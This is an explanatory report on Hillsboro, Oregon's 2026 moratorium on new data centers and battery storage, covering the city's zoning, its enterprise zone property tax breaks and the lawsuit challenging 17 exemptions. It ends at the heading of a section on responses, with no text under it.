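# Hillsboro, Oregon's 2026 moratorium on new data centers and battery storage

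## What did Hillsboro decide, and why does the city have so many data centers?

On July 27, 2026, the City Council of Hillsboro, Oregon, voted to stop accepting land use applications for new or expanded data centers for 120 days. The pause also covers battery energy storage systems (BESS), which store electricity in large batteries and supply it later to the grid or a customer. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*, reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting that the vote was unanimous and that no other Oregon city had enacted such a moratorium, though some already excluded data centers through zoning.

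Before building, developers file a land use application, which asks the city for permission to use a site for a given purpose. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), companies that applied before the vote may continue their projects, and the pause does not cover small facilities that serve another business on the same site. The Oregon Legislature had separately halted new property tax breaks for data centers for a year from June 2026. People often call that halt a moratorium too, but it does not stop anyone from building.

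### The city and its zoning code

Hillsboro is a western suburb of Portland, in Washington County, built on former farmland. Intel opened its first campus there in the 1980s, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Business Infrastructure and Utilities in Hillsboro*, and so many technology companies followed that the area became known as the Silicon Forest. A mayor and council set city policy. At the time of the vote, Beach Pace was mayor and Rob Harris was council president. City manager Robby Hammond ran the staff, including the economic and community development department under Dan Dias.

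A zoning code divides a city's land into zones and lists what people may build in each. Hillsboro's Community Development Code has more than 30 zones, and the council makes the final decision on most land use matters, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro City Zoning Code*. State law requires the Planning Commission to hold a public hearing before the council can change the code, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*. The timetable in the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* allowed two months for this, from a public notice on August 5 to a second reading on October 6. During a land use moratorium, the city takes no applications of a certain kind, so nobody can file under the old rules while it works out new ones.

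A data center is a building that houses computers that store and process data for websites, businesses and AI systems. The City of Hillsboro distinguishes three common models. A single company builds an "enterprise" data center, usually a small one, for its own use. In a "colocation" data center, a landlord provides space, power, cooling and security, and tenants bring their own equipment. "Hyperscale" data centers are very large and have room to grow rapidly. Colocation is the most common model in Hillsboro, so the name on a building often gives little indication of whose computers are inside.

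### Why data centers came to Hillsboro

Undersea cables are Hillsboro's oldest attraction for data centers. The city is inland, but several cables that come ashore on the Oregon coast continue underground to Hillsboro, where they meet the networks of American carriers. The City of Hillsboro lists six, with links to Japan, China, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Alaska, and says that 38 carriers connect the city to the rest of the country. (Data Center Frontier's *Subsea Cables, Tech Workforce Boost Portland Data Center Market* puts the number of cables at seven.) Servers next to this junction can exchange data with Asia and other American cities with little delay. At least one cable, Jupiter, which runs to Japan and the Philippines, effectively ends inside a data center, since its Oregon terminal equipment is in Flexential's Brookwood building. The oldest of the six, Southern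 Cross, dates from 2000, long before the current demand for AI.

Making chips takes a great deal of power, and *Oregon Data Centers* (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026) traces the data center boom partly to the dense electrical infrastructure that grew up around Intel's factories. Portland General Electric (PGE), the investor-owned utility that supplies the city, has three substations in the industrial district. However, Thompson and Lenoir found that securing power now takes much longer and that some active projects have struggled to get enough to run at full size.

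Hillsboro also had large, flat parcels already zoned for industry, some of which had recently been fields. Oregon Business' *Data Fields* reports that the data center company QTS was completing a 92-acre data center on former farmland, and that just to the south the Japanese firm NTT was building on 47 acres where SolarWorld, a German solar panel maker, had once employed roughly 1,000 people. Missoula Current's *In Oregon suburb, data center boom spurs protests, lawsuit* reports that the Shute-Meierjurgen Farmstead, which dates from the 1880s, once looked out over 600 acres of pasture and orchard and now has fewer than four, with data centers and warehouses around it.

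Such land has since become scarce. Thompson and Lenoir report that the last open plots in the area's enterprise zones, where new business investment can be exempt from local property tax for three to five years, sold in 2024 at sharply higher prices. They calculate that Oregon's supply of data centers grew 29% a year between 2020 and 2025, and expect it to grow 7% a year over the next five years.

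It is harder to say how much the tax breaks mattered. In 2020 The Columbian's *Another huge Hillsboro data center will start construction this summer* credited them with making Hillsboro a hub, but noted that building continued after the city began to limit the savings in 2016. Tammy Carpenter, a school board member who is suing over the tax breaks, argues that the companies want to be in Hillsboro anyway. The cables and substations lend her argument some support, but they don't show that as many companies would have come without the tax breaks. Operators advertise the tax breaks along with the power and fiber connections. In *Hillsboro Data Centers*, a page from the online industry directory Data Center Map, the entry for one Stack Infrastructure building mentions that it is close to a PGE substation, connects directly to a local fiber ring and is in the enterprise zone.

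Hillsboro's zoning code put few obstacles in the way of data centers and had no separate category for them. The January 2025 text on eCode360, an online library of local laws, lists "data storage, processing and information technology centers" as examples of "industrial services", along with truck stops, welding shops, exterminators and carpet-cleaning plants. The category is meant for businesses that repair or service machinery, equipment and products, though a data center campus may cover 90 acres and draw as much power as a town. Industrial services could locate in most of the city's industrial zones, so data centers could too.

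It also determined who made the decision. In most industrial zones, a data center needed a Type II review, which the City of Hillsboro describes as a public notice, an administrative decision and an opportunity to appeal. City staff make that decision without a council vote. Kipperlyn Sinclair, a council member and another of the plaintiffs, told Missoula Current that elected officials were "giving away our governing authority" this way, and called for a Type III review with a public hearing and a recorded vote.

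Still, the code did not allow data centers everywhere. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Centers and Hillsboro* (2026), a set of slides, notes that certain industrial zones allowed them only on a percentage of the area or as an accessory to another use. The city had also limited or prohibited them in Jackson East and Meek, the parts of North Hillsboro it had most recently set aside for industry. So Hillsboro was holding some of its newest industrial land for other employers before the protests of 2026. In June of that year, the council asked staff to work on a separate category and definition for data centers, the City of Hillsboro reported after a work session.

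### How many data centers there are

Published counts run from 16 to 35, mostly because people are counting different things. The highest comes from Data Center Map. The city publishes its own figures, which Right Now Oregon's *Hillsboro Expands Data Center Discussion* (2026) reported in their June version. A third set of figures, for acreage only, comes from the lawsuit against the tax breaks, in 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review* (2026). (1000 Friends is a land use nonprofit and the lead plaintiff.)

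| Who gives the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Map, July 2026, cited by Bartholomew | 35 | Entries in a directory |
| City of Hillsboro, March 2026 | 18 sites, 429 acres | Sites built or under construction |
| City, June 2026, in Right Now Oregon | 16 sites, 346 acres | Completed sites |
| City, June 2026, in Right Now Oregon | 5 sites, 124 acres | Sites under construction or seeking permits |
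| City, June 2026, in Right Now Oregon | 5 sites, 177 acres | Possible sites with no permit application yet |
| 1000 Friends of Oregon, June 2026 | 436 acres, plus 50 | Land that data centers occupy, plus land under construction |

The city counts sites, which can each hold several buildings, while Data Center Map counts entries, which can each be a single building, a whole campus or a plan. An earlier version of Data Center Map's Hillsboro page shows how this inflates the total. Of its 12 entries, three are for Aligned Data Centers: one for each of two buildings and one for the campus that contains both. Another entry is a QTS campus with no address yet, and another is in Forest Grove, a different city. The directory can also undercount, since Data Center Map's *Portland Data Centers* once listed several Hillsboro buildings under Portland. The July list may have fewer such errors, but 35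 is best read as a rough count of buildings and projects.

The city's June figures are the best ones to use for most purposes. They list 21 sites on about 470 acres, with 16 sites complete. The city says this is roughly 8% of the North Hillsboro Industrial Area. It gave the same percentage for 429 acres in March, and both round to 8% if the area covers about 5,600 acres. Adding the five possible sites would bring the total to 647 acres, or between 11% and 12% of an area that size. Individual sites range from 3.5 to 95 acres.

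The lawsuit's total of 486 acres is close to the city's 470, but the breakdowns differ. 1000 Friends of Oregon listed 436 acres as occupied, citing no source for the acreage, while the city counted only 346 acres as complete. The 436 acres most likely include sites still under construction, as the city's similar March figure did. If so, 436 acres is about right for the land committed to data centers but too high for the land they already occupy.

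Some press reports mixed these figures. Willamette Week's *Opponents Sue to Block 17 Proposed Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) combined the city's count of 21 sites with the lawsuit's figure of 436 acres, whereas Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* (2026) kept the 21 sites paired with 470 acres. The "17 proposed data centers" in the Willamette Week headline are 17 applications for tax breaks. The City of Hillsboro says the applications covered 11 sites, seven of which already had working data centers.

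### How much of the cluster serves AI

Nobody has published a figure for how much of Hillsboro's data center activity is for AI. The closest available source is a 2025 study by the real estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle, which the City of Hillsboro cites. It found that 80% of the city's data centers support "technology industries and development", 15% support cloud computing and 5% support telecommunications. Right Now Oregon describes the 80% as a share of capacity, not of the number of data centers. AI is not a separate category and could fall under either of the first two. Colocation makes AI's share even harder to determine, because tenants decide what their machines do and can change it without constructing a new building.

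Hillsboro had a cluster of data centers before the AI boom. The City of Hillsboro's map *Hillsboro's Digital Infrastructure* (2020), from two years before ChatGPT appeared, marks more than a dozen, including sites of Adobe, Digital Realty, Flexential, NTT and QTS. Meta, a social media company, was one of the largest early tenants and leased multiple buildings from QTS in advance, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hillsboro Data Center Market Boosted by Significant Pre-Leasing*. Dias told the council in June 2026 that most data centers in the Pacific Northwest support the tech industry, much of which is in Hillsboro (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’*).

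AI probably accounts for a larger share of what companies now want to build in Hillsboro than of what already stands there. A petition by 1000 Friends of Oregon lists companies that won tax breaks in the spring of 2026, including Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The list also includes Adobe, Dropbox and colocation companies, which rent data center space to tenants who may not use it for AI. Many opponents do not distinguish between data centers built for AI and those that store things like bank records. Axios wrote that data centers have become "a stand-in for broader anger at an AI future".

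## What tax breaks did data centers receive, and why was there a rush for them in spring 2026?

Oregon's standard enterprise zone program let companies avoid all local property tax on new data center buildings and equipment in Hillsboro for three to five years. In March 2026 the Oregon Legislature voted to stop granting these exemptions to data centers, but the change did not take effect until June. In between, eight companies filed 17 applications in Hillsboro.

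The program began in 1985 and had 73 zones by 2026, 18 of them urban, according to McDonald's *HB 4084 C Staff Measure Summary* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Hillsboro established its own zone in 2006. Data centers did not exist when Oregon created the program, according to The Bulletin's *Oregon property tax breaks go largely to Big Tech, with varied results*, and no one capped the tax a community could waive.

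### How an exemption works

A company must apply for an exemption before it starts work, and NTT warns prospective tenants of its Hillsboro data centers that they otherwise get no exemption on that property. Tenants can apply for exemptions on their own equipment if each item, or each integrated system, costs at least $50,000. One building can therefore have several exemptions, with the landlord's covering the structure and each tenant's covering its equipment.

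Companies apply to the local zone manager, who is Hillsboro's economic development director, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Q&A* (2026). The city and the company sign an agreement, and the city must post the terms online for 21 days with the company's name removed. Washington County's assessment department also approves the application, but the city council does not vote on it.

The company later files a claim with the county assessor, who can grant or deny the exemption under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 285C*, the state's enterprise zone law. A Digital Realty subsidiary had to pay $3.42 million in tax on two Hillsboro data centers because it filed its paperwork incorrectly at this stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center's Property Tax Break Denial Affirmed by Oregon Judge* (2026).

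The exemption covers new buildings, machinery and equipment, but not land or anything already on the tax rolls. The City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro Enterprise Zone Program* (2025) lists the conditions. A business new to the city must create one job, while one already there must increase its workforce in the zone by 10% or one job, whichever is greater. The company must also maintain employment during the exemption, buy more from Hillsboro firms each year, and, if it is in the northern industrial area, invest at least $1 million.

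Average pay has to reach 102% of Oregon's minimum wage in the first three years ($16.63 an hour in 2025) and 125% in the fourth and fifth ($20.38). One resident told the council that this was "not the definition of a living wage", Bartholomew reported. The requirement probably makes little difference to most data center staff, since the state's economic development agency puts average data center pay in Oregon at $213,000 a year. But the program still requires little of employers. Virginia's data center exemption, by comparison, requires at least 50 new jobs paying more than 150% of the local average wage, according to Fortune (2026).

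Companies also pay fees, starting with an application fee of 0.1% of the planned investment, up to $50,000. The annual community service fee is a percentage of the tax the company avoided that year. If the company avoids less than $20,000 in tax per job, the fee is zero for three years and 25% in years four and five. Otherwise it is 33% for three years and then 50%. In years four and five, companies also pay a school support fee of 15% of the avoided tax.

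### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a new building and servers in North Hillsboro and employs 10 people there. The city's guide uses an example tax rate of $17 per $1,000 of value. Actual rates vary by location because they combine the levies of the county, schools and other local bodies. One area in Washington County's *Table 6a* had a rate of $13.34 in 2025–26. The example rate is close to the average for Hillsboro's data centers. The City of Hillsboro reports that they had about $11 billion in property in 2025, of which $7.2 billion was exempt, and owed $61.1 million in tax. That is about $16 per $1,000 of taxable value.

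At $17, the company avoids $1.7 million a year, or $170,000 per job, so it pays the higher community service fee.

| | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax avoided | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 | $8,500,000 |
| Community service fee | $561,000 | $850,000 | $3,383,000 |
| School support fee | None | $255,000 | $510,000 |
| Application fee | | | $50,000 |
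| Company's net saving | | | $4,557,000 |

The company saves about 54% of the tax it would otherwise pay, though actual savings would shrink over time as its servers lose value and the tax on them falls. It would need more than 85 employees to qualify for the lower fee, and some Hillsboro data centers have far fewer. According to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Data Centers Race for Tax Breaks as Hillsboro Applications Surge* (2026), TikTok's data center has 11 local employees and will save $5.5 million in 2026, while X's has nine and will save $3.3 million.

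The city receives the community service fee and spends it on job training, scholarships and help for small businesses, not on general services. School districts and the State School Fund receive the school support fee. In this example, local taxing bodies forgo $8.5 million, while only $510,000 of the fees goes to schools and none goes to the county's general budget.

### What House Bill 4084 paused

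House Bill 4084 was originally meant to make enterprise zones more generous. Governor Tina Kotek proposed letting some exemptions last as long as 10 years and at first opposed excluding data centers, according to *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (VanderHart, 2026). State senator Jeff Golden planned an amendment to bar data centers from the tax breaks. The bill then disappeared from the agenda of the committee he co-chaired and reappeared in a budget committee, where Representative Nancy Nathanson proposed a temporary pause instead, which Kotek supported. Some rural Republicans objected, including Senator Mike McLane, who said data centers had created hundreds of long-term jobs in Crook County.

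Under the Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026), no data center project can receive a new enterprise zone authorization until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends. This pause could last into fall 2027 or later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), although it is usually called a one-year pause. The bill also prevents data centers from extending an exemption beyond three years, and that limit remains after the pause ends.

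The pause began when the bill took effect, on the 91st day after the 2026 session ended. Davis Wright Tremaine gives that date as June 5, and the City of Hillsboro gives it as June 6. If the session ended on March 6, the date LegiPlex's *Oregon House Bill HB4084* (2026) gives for the bill's final text, June 5 is correct. The one-day difference probably did not matter to the 17 applications, because the county approved them around June 4, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon.

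The pause applies to only one of three state programs that reduce property taxes for data centers. Albertine and Held (2026) compared all three programs for Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, in *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*.

| Program | Length of tax break | Open to data centers during the pause? | Data center tax waived in a year | Where data centers mainly use it |
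|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard enterprise zone | 3 to 5 years before the bill; at most 3 for data centers after it | No | $39.1 million | Washington and Multnomah counties |
| Long-term rural enterprise zone | Up to 15 years | Yes | $233.6 million | Crook, Morrow, Umatilla and Wasco counties |
| Strategic Investment Program | 15 years, partial exemption | Yes | $32 million | Morrow and Umatilla counties |

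By these figures, the legislature paused the source of only about 13% of the tax breaks. Companies with approved exemptions keep them even if they have not started building. A very large project in Hillsboro might still qualify for the Strategic Investment Program, which requires an investment of at least $500 million, according to Philomath News.

The state also had to define "data center." Albertine and Held quote a temporary rule, in effect until December 1, 2026, that covers buildings whose primary commercial purpose is to store, process, transmit or retrieve data. It excludes server rooms that only support another business, such as those in a chip factory.

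### Why companies rushed to apply

Companies had a strong reason to file in the three months between the vote and the start of the pause. Those that applied in time could receive a five-year exemption, while those that waited would get nothing until at least fall 2027, and then no more than three years. The application fee was at most $50,000 for a tax break worth millions, and companies did not have to build anything if their plans changed.

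The earliest applications that 1000 Friends of Oregon describes came in late March, and several more followed in the last 10 days of April. CoreWeave signed three on May 1. The City of Hillsboro estimated that applications received after May 7 would be too late to complete the approval process.

Seven of the 17 applications were for further investment in data centers that were already operating. The other ten were for four vacant sites that companies had already bought for data centers. NTT filed six applications for one address on Jackson School Road, one for each phase of a project. The 17 applications therefore involve at most four new data center sites, although each could have several buildings.

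Some applicants may be tenants rather than builders. One of CoreWeave's three addresses is on Schaaf Street, where QTS has a row of buildings, so CoreWeave may simply be installing computers in someone else's data center. (Daily Tidings gives a total of 18 applications, citing the watchdog group Tax Fairness Oregon, but the city's count of 17 fits the petition.)

The tax breaks are substantial even when the sites are counted correctly. NTT's six exemptions each last five years and begin in different years from 2036 to 2046, so parts of the campus could be exempt until 2051. 1000 Friends of Oregon is challenging this schedule in court.

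The city says it had no choice but to approve the applications. State law requires staff to approve any application that meets the rules in force when the company files it. Patrick Preston, a spokesperson for the city manager, told Philomath News that legislators could have let local governments reject applications before the pause began but did not. The state has the final say on zone policy, but the council helps set the rules that staff apply, including the community service fee and local wage standards. In June the council asked staff to study changes to how it uses the fee, according to the City of Hillsboro's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026).

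### How much the tax breaks are worth

Data centers in Hillsboro are receiving about $84 million in tax breaks in 2026, or nearly $300,000 per job, according to figures from The Oregonian cited in a petition by 1000 Friends of Oregon. Other published figures range from $85 million to $90 million. VanderHart, also citing The Oregonian, puts the total for the year before at $45 million. These figures seem to be the tax waived before subtracting the fees that companies pay, so the net benefit is smaller.

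The two figures work out to a little over 280 jobs. In 2016, Hillsboro's data centers employed 86 people and received about $36,000 in tax breaks per job, according to The Columbian. Employment has roughly tripled since then, and the tax break per job has risen about eightfold.

The larger figure of about $450 million is the statewide total for a year of property tax breaks for data centers under all three programs, most of it in rural counties. In *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers*, Jody Wiser, who founded Tax Fairness Oregon and is suing over the Hillsboro exemptions, attributes $360 million to The Dalles, Prineville, and Umatilla and Morrow counties, and $90 million, about a fifth of the total, to Hillsboro.

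Business Oregon's figures total only about $305 million, probably because they are a year older. Its slides list $68.3 million for all businesses in the standard enterprise zone program. That fits the previous year, when Hillsboro's $45 million was two-thirds of the program, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Considers Bigger Tax Breaks for Data Centers Despite Soaring Water Use*.

### What the city says it gets in return

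The City of Hillsboro points to jobs, fees and later tax revenue. Its job figures are for all of Oregon and come from the accounting firm PwC, which estimated that data centers created 9,310 direct jobs in 2023 and another 38,380 through suppliers and workers' spending. Business Oregon, which is more cautious, counts 7,600 direct jobs in 2025 and estimates the indirect contribution at 1.7 to 2 times the direct one, while PwC's estimate for jobs is more than four times. Neither source shows how many jobs Hillsboro gained from its exemptions. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026) concludes that data centers generally employ relatively few people once they are running but bring a lot of investment and construction work.

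The city says the fees have helped support about 4,648 first-generation and low-income students through a Portland Community College program, as well as apprenticeships for high school students. But the city chooses how to spend this money, and it doesn't replace the tax that would have gone to schools, parks and the county.

Tax revenue is the city's strongest point. Data centers and related businesses owed $61.1 million in 2025 even with the exemptions, and each exemption eventually ends. After that, a building stays on the tax rolls permanently, but a company can replace the equipment inside after paying tax on it for at least one year. It can then apply for a new exemption on the replacement, if the program is open to data centers at the time. In 2025, nearly two decades after the city set up its zone, about 65% of the value of Hillsboro's data centers was exempt. Much of that must be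 recent construction, but regular replacement of servers could keep the exempt share high even if construction stopped.

### Would the companies have built anyway?

This revenue counts in favor of the exemption only if the companies would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In the example above, local bodies collect $3.9 million in fees over five years instead of $8.5 million in tax. Over that period, the exemption pays for itself only if it is the deciding factor for more than 54% of such investment. Taxes after the fifth year would lower that threshold, while the cost of serving the new buildings would raise it.

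Some evidence suggests that companies would have come to Hillsboro for smaller tax breaks. According to the Associated Press (2018), QTS paid $26 million for the land for its 92-acre data center in 2017, a year after Hillsboro tied the value of the tax breaks to the number of jobs created. This shows only that a smaller tax break did not deter QTS, and nobody has seen what the industry would do in Hillsboro without any tax break.

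The spring applications are harder to interpret. Every site was either an existing data center or land that a company had already bought for one, so the companies had chosen Hillsboro before they applied. But they could reasonably have expected an exemption when they bought the land, since staff had to approve any company that qualified.

Wiser argues that Oregon could end its property tax breaks and still be the best deal on the West Coast, because California and Washington offer data centers no such breaks and Oregon has no sales tax. Wiser estimates that the lack of a sales tax has saved Amazon $3 billion on $39.3 billion of investment in eastern Oregon, or almost 8%. The company in the example saves less than 5% of its investment through the enterprise zone after fees. If Wiser's estimate is right, House Bill 4084 left Oregon's larger tax advantage in place. Having no sales tax is less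 of an advantage over Washington, which waives sales tax on server equipment in some counties.

The data center industry cares enough about Oregon's tax breaks to advertise them. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield ranks the state's tax policies for data centers as the most favorable in the world, tied with those of Hong Kong and Doha, according to *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement* (Brannan, 2026). But companies would advertise and claim a tax break even if it didn't change where they built.

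Business Oregon reports a "programmatic ROI" of 29.16 for standard enterprise zones, compared with 1.18 for the rural version. Its slides don't show how it calculated the figure, which covers every kind of business in the program. The figure would support the exemption for data centers only if it excluded investment that would have happened anyway. Evidence is also limited in Washington state, where ProPublica reports that critics doubt that data centers drawn by cheap electricity also needed a tax break, and that the state committees overseeing tax programs had carried out only one audit, seven years earlier.

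Hillsboro would probably have attracted much of its data center investment with smaller tax breaks, given its cables and what happened after 2016. It is less clear what would have happened without any tax breaks. The exemption may matter most to tenants, who can compare finished buildings in several cities when deciding where to put their computers.

### How the loss reaches schools

Oregon spreads the loss of school funding from Hillsboro's tax breaks across the state. It combines most local school property tax with state money and divides the total among districts, mainly by enrollment. When Hillsboro waives tax, the state sends its school district more to compensate, which leaves less for every other district. Legislators can fill the gap from other revenue, but then the state budget bears the cost.

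Wiser estimates that schools across Oregon lose $150 million of the $450 million in annual tax breaks for data centers. At the same proportion, schools would lose about $28 million of Hillsboro's $84 million. Philomath News put the annual loss to the State School Fund from data centers at "hundreds of millions", which seems too high. Its article cites a study by the research group Good Jobs First that found a loss of $275 million in 2024, but that total covers tax breaks for all kinds of business.

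If Hillsboro's data centers paid full tax, the $28 million would be shared across the state and would not solve any one district's budget problems. Tammy Carpenter, a school board member in neighboring Beaverton, cites that district's $16.6 million shortfall in the lawsuit, but Beaverton would receive only a small part of the money.

The formula also weakens Hillsboro's incentive to limit the exemptions, because the city receives the community service fees while school districts as far away as the Idaho border share the loss in school funding. This is why the Oregon Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, joined the lawsuit over a local tax program. Wiser told Philomath News that the union has the strongest standing of any plaintiff.

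## What does the lawsuit over the tax breaks claim, and where does it stand?

On June 22, 2026, twelve petitioners asked the Washington County Circuit Court to cancel the tax exemptions tied to all 17 spring applications. They argue that city and county staff had no power to grant exemptions that outlast the enterprise zone, and that staff skipped steps that state law requires. The case, number 26CV30954, was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

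### Who is suing whom

Four of the petitioners are organizations: 1000 Friends of Oregon, Tax Fairness Oregon, the environmental group Tualatin Riverkeepers and the Oregon Education Association, which represents about 41,000 educators. The other eight are individuals. Hillsboro council member Kipperlyn Sinclair, Beaverton school board member Tammy Carpenter and Jody Wiser of Tax Fairness Oregon are suing in a personal capacity. The rest are three farmers (Jacob Roloff, Aaron Nichols and Lisa Goldbeck) and two Hillsboro homeowners (Karna Sheth and Audrey Hansen).

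The petition by 1000 Friends of Oregon describes what each of them stands to lose. Data centers surround one of Goldbeck's two farms, and Nichols has a child whose special education plan the school district has not funded. Mostly, though, the harm is indirect: the petitioners pay local taxes or use local services, and each exemption leaves less money for those services. In a press release, 1000 Friends of Oregon quoted Roloff as having "no electoral say" in Hillsboro, because the farm is outside the city limits. (The petition calls Roloff a city resident.)

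The respondents are the city, the county and three officials: city manager Robby Hammond, economic development director Dan Dias, and county assessment and taxation director Eric Olson. Dias and Olson signed many of the approvals.

The companies are in the case as "opposite parties", Oregon's term for private parties in this kind of proceeding. They are NTT, QTS, CoreWeave, Adobe, Dropbox, Flexential, Nvidia and a pair of companies called SI POR03E and SI POR03F, which probably belong to Stack Infrastructure. The petitioners want the companies to lose their exemptions but do not ask them for money. They ask the city and county to pay the petitioners' legal fees.

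### What a writ of review allows

A writ of review is an Oregon court procedure for testing whether a local body's decision was lawful. The court orders the city and county to hand over the records of their decisions on the tax breaks, then checks each decision against its record. It can modify, reverse or annul a decision, or tell the city or county how to proceed.

State law allows five grounds for review, and the petitioners use four of them:

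1. The city and county exceeded their authority.
2. They did not follow the required procedure.
3. Substantial evidence did not support their findings.
4. They misread the law.

The petition does not include the fifth ground, that a decision is unconstitutional. It also leaves out some of the petitioners' public complaints. In the press release, for example, Sinclair objects that the zone links wealthy industrial areas with poorer neighborhoods and so subsidizes companies without helping the people who live there, but none of the four counts depends on this objection.

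The petition makes a separate claim for each applicant, treating the two SI POR03 companies as one, and repeats the same four counts in each claim. The lawyers explain their reasoning in full only for NTT, then apply it to the others "with equal force". Because the claims are separate, the judge could annul some exemptions and leave others in place.

A writ of review is available only when a local body acts in a "judicial or quasi-judicial" role, which roughly means applying existing rules to a particular case. In case the judge decides these approvals do not qualify, the petitioners also make the same claims under the Uniform Declaratory Judgments Act, which lets a court declare people's legal rights.

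### Can an exemption outlast its zone?

In the first count, the petitioners argue that NTT's six contracts, for a campus on farmland along Jackson School Road, begin after Hillsboro's enterprise zone ends. The council renewed the zone for ten years in 2017, and the petitioners cite a state law that ends a zone on June 30 of its tenth year, which would be June 30, 2027. They also cite a state law that ends all existing zones on June 30, 2032. All six contracts begin after both dates.

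| NTT contract | Exemption period | Start, in years after Hillsboro's zone ends (2027) | Start, in years after all existing zones end (2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL11-A | 2036–2041 | 9 | 4 |
| HIL11-B | 2038–2043 | 11 | 6 |
| HIL11-C | 2040–2045 | 13 | 8 |
| HIL11-D | 2042–2047 | 15 | 10 |
| HIL11-E | 2044–2049 | 17 | 12 |
| HIL11-F | 2046–2051 | 19 | 14 |

The first phase of the campus would become taxable in 2041 and the last in 2051. Philomath News described a single application for five incentives and, in some cases, 25 years of back-to-back exemptions. However, the petition lists six applications, and the six exemptions together span 15 years.

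The other 11 applications involve shorter waits.

| Applicant | Applications | Exemption period | Compared with June 30, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexential | 1 | 2033–2037 | Begins after it |
| CoreWeave | 3 | 2030–2036 (two), 2031–2037 | Begin before, end after |
| SI POR03 companies | 2 | 2030–2035, 2031–2036 | Begin before, end after |
| QTS | 2 | 2031–2036, possibly others | Begins before, ends after |
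| Dropbox | 1 | 2029–2033 | Begins before, ends after |
| Adobe | 1 | 2026–2032 | Ends at about the same time |
| Nvidia | 1 | 2027–2031 | Ends before it |

(Some of these periods appear to last four or six years, although an exemption can last no more than five. The contracts probably count tax years in different ways.)

One of two possible readings of the petitioners' argument is that no exemption may run past the end of its zone. That would make all 17 exemptions invalid, since even Nvidia's continues beyond June 2027. It would also mean that full five-year exemptions in a ten-year zone had to begin in the first five years. That would be an odd way to run the program, and it would cast doubt on earlier Hillsboro exemptions that nobody is challenging.

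A narrower reading, which seems more plausible, is that an exemption cannot begin after its zone has ended. This reading would cover all six NTT contracts and Flexential's even if the council renewed the zone up to the 2032 limit. If the zone ended in 2027, the reading would also cover most of the other contracts.

The city could reply that the zone only has to exist when staff approve an application. Some delay is normal, since a company must apply before it starts work and gets the exemption later. But NTT's delay is 10 to 20 years, and its contracts depend on both the council and the legislature continuing to renew the program, unless renewal does not matter. Even if the legislature lifted the 2032 limit and the council renewed the zone for another ten years in 2027, the zone would expire in 2037, before five of the six NTT exemptions began.

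The council seems to have seen a problem with such arrangements before the lawsuit. In June, according to the City of Hillsboro, it asked staff for lobbying points on changes to state law, including "limitations for phased applications/awards". The request may suggest that the city thinks current law allows the NTT contracts, and it does not mean that they are unlawful.

### Which steps did the city allegedly skip?

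The best-known part of the second count is about public notice. The petitioners say the city did not post the complete terms of the contracts and approvals on its website for 21 days. Posting a summary would not answer the complaint.

According to the petition, the city and Dropbox signed a contract around May 8, and the city approved the application around May 27, 19 days later. The signed contract therefore could not have been online for 21 days before the approval, though the city might have posted the terms before signing, or the law might allow some of the 21 days to come after approval. For the other applicants, at least 21 days passed between signing and approval.

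Before approving an application, the city must hold a conference with the company and tell the county in time for it to take part. The petitioners also allege that the city told the county too late and did not attach written summaries of the conferences to the applications, and that the city and county did not make all the findings the law requires.

The petitioners write that staff acted "without authorization or oversight from their respective public bodies", but they also say that the council's 2017 resolution made the city manager, or someone the manager chose, responsible for the zone. This weakens their complaint that the council did not vote, because the council had already delegated at least some authority over the zone. The dispute is over whether that authority covered these contracts.

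The procedural claims are hard to judge without the city's records. The lawyers said they expected further investigation to support some of them, including those about when the city and county approved the applications. They also reserved the right to amend the petition after seeing the full record.

If the mistakes did happen, the court might take them seriously. The Oregon Tax Court was strict with Digital Realty in January 2026, after the company put claims from its 2017 and 2023 applications on the same form, Bloomberg Law reported. But Digital Realty lost money over its own paperwork, and a judge may be more reluctant to let companies lose exemptions because of the city's mistakes.

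### Evidence and the meaning of the law

In the third count, the petitioners claim that the applications lacked some required information and that the record does not support the city's findings. For NTT, they say the city had to find that the investment, its jobs or its activities would "significantly enhance the local economy", promote the zone's purposes and increase employment there. They say the city either made no such findings or had too little evidence for them.

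This could be a serious problem for the later NTT phases. According to Philomath News, the plaintiffs say the contracts give little detail about when the company will build, how large the buildings will be or how many jobs they will create. It is hard to see what evidence staff could have had in 2026 about jobs in a building whose exemption starts in 2046. However, the petitioners say this finding is necessary because NTT belongs to a particular legal category of business, and the city may dispute that.

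In the fourth count, the petitioners claim that the city and county misread the law. This adds little to the other three counts, because they ask the judge to accept it to the extent that the judge accepts those.

### Why the city might not get a second chance

A local government that skips a public notice can usually post the notice, repeat the decision and reach the same result, but the petitioners say House Bill 4084 prevents this. They do not explain why at length, but their reasoning seems to be that any replacement approval would be a new one, and the state has paused new approvals for data centers since early June 2026.

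So a company could lose its whole exemption over a 21-day posting error. The city's best response may be to argue that correcting the paperwork for an existing approval does not create a new one. If the court agreed, it could send the applications back for the missing steps, and the companies might keep their five-year terms. This remedy would be less likely to save the NTT contracts if they failed on the first count, because posting them for longer would not change their dates.

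### How the city, county and companies have responded

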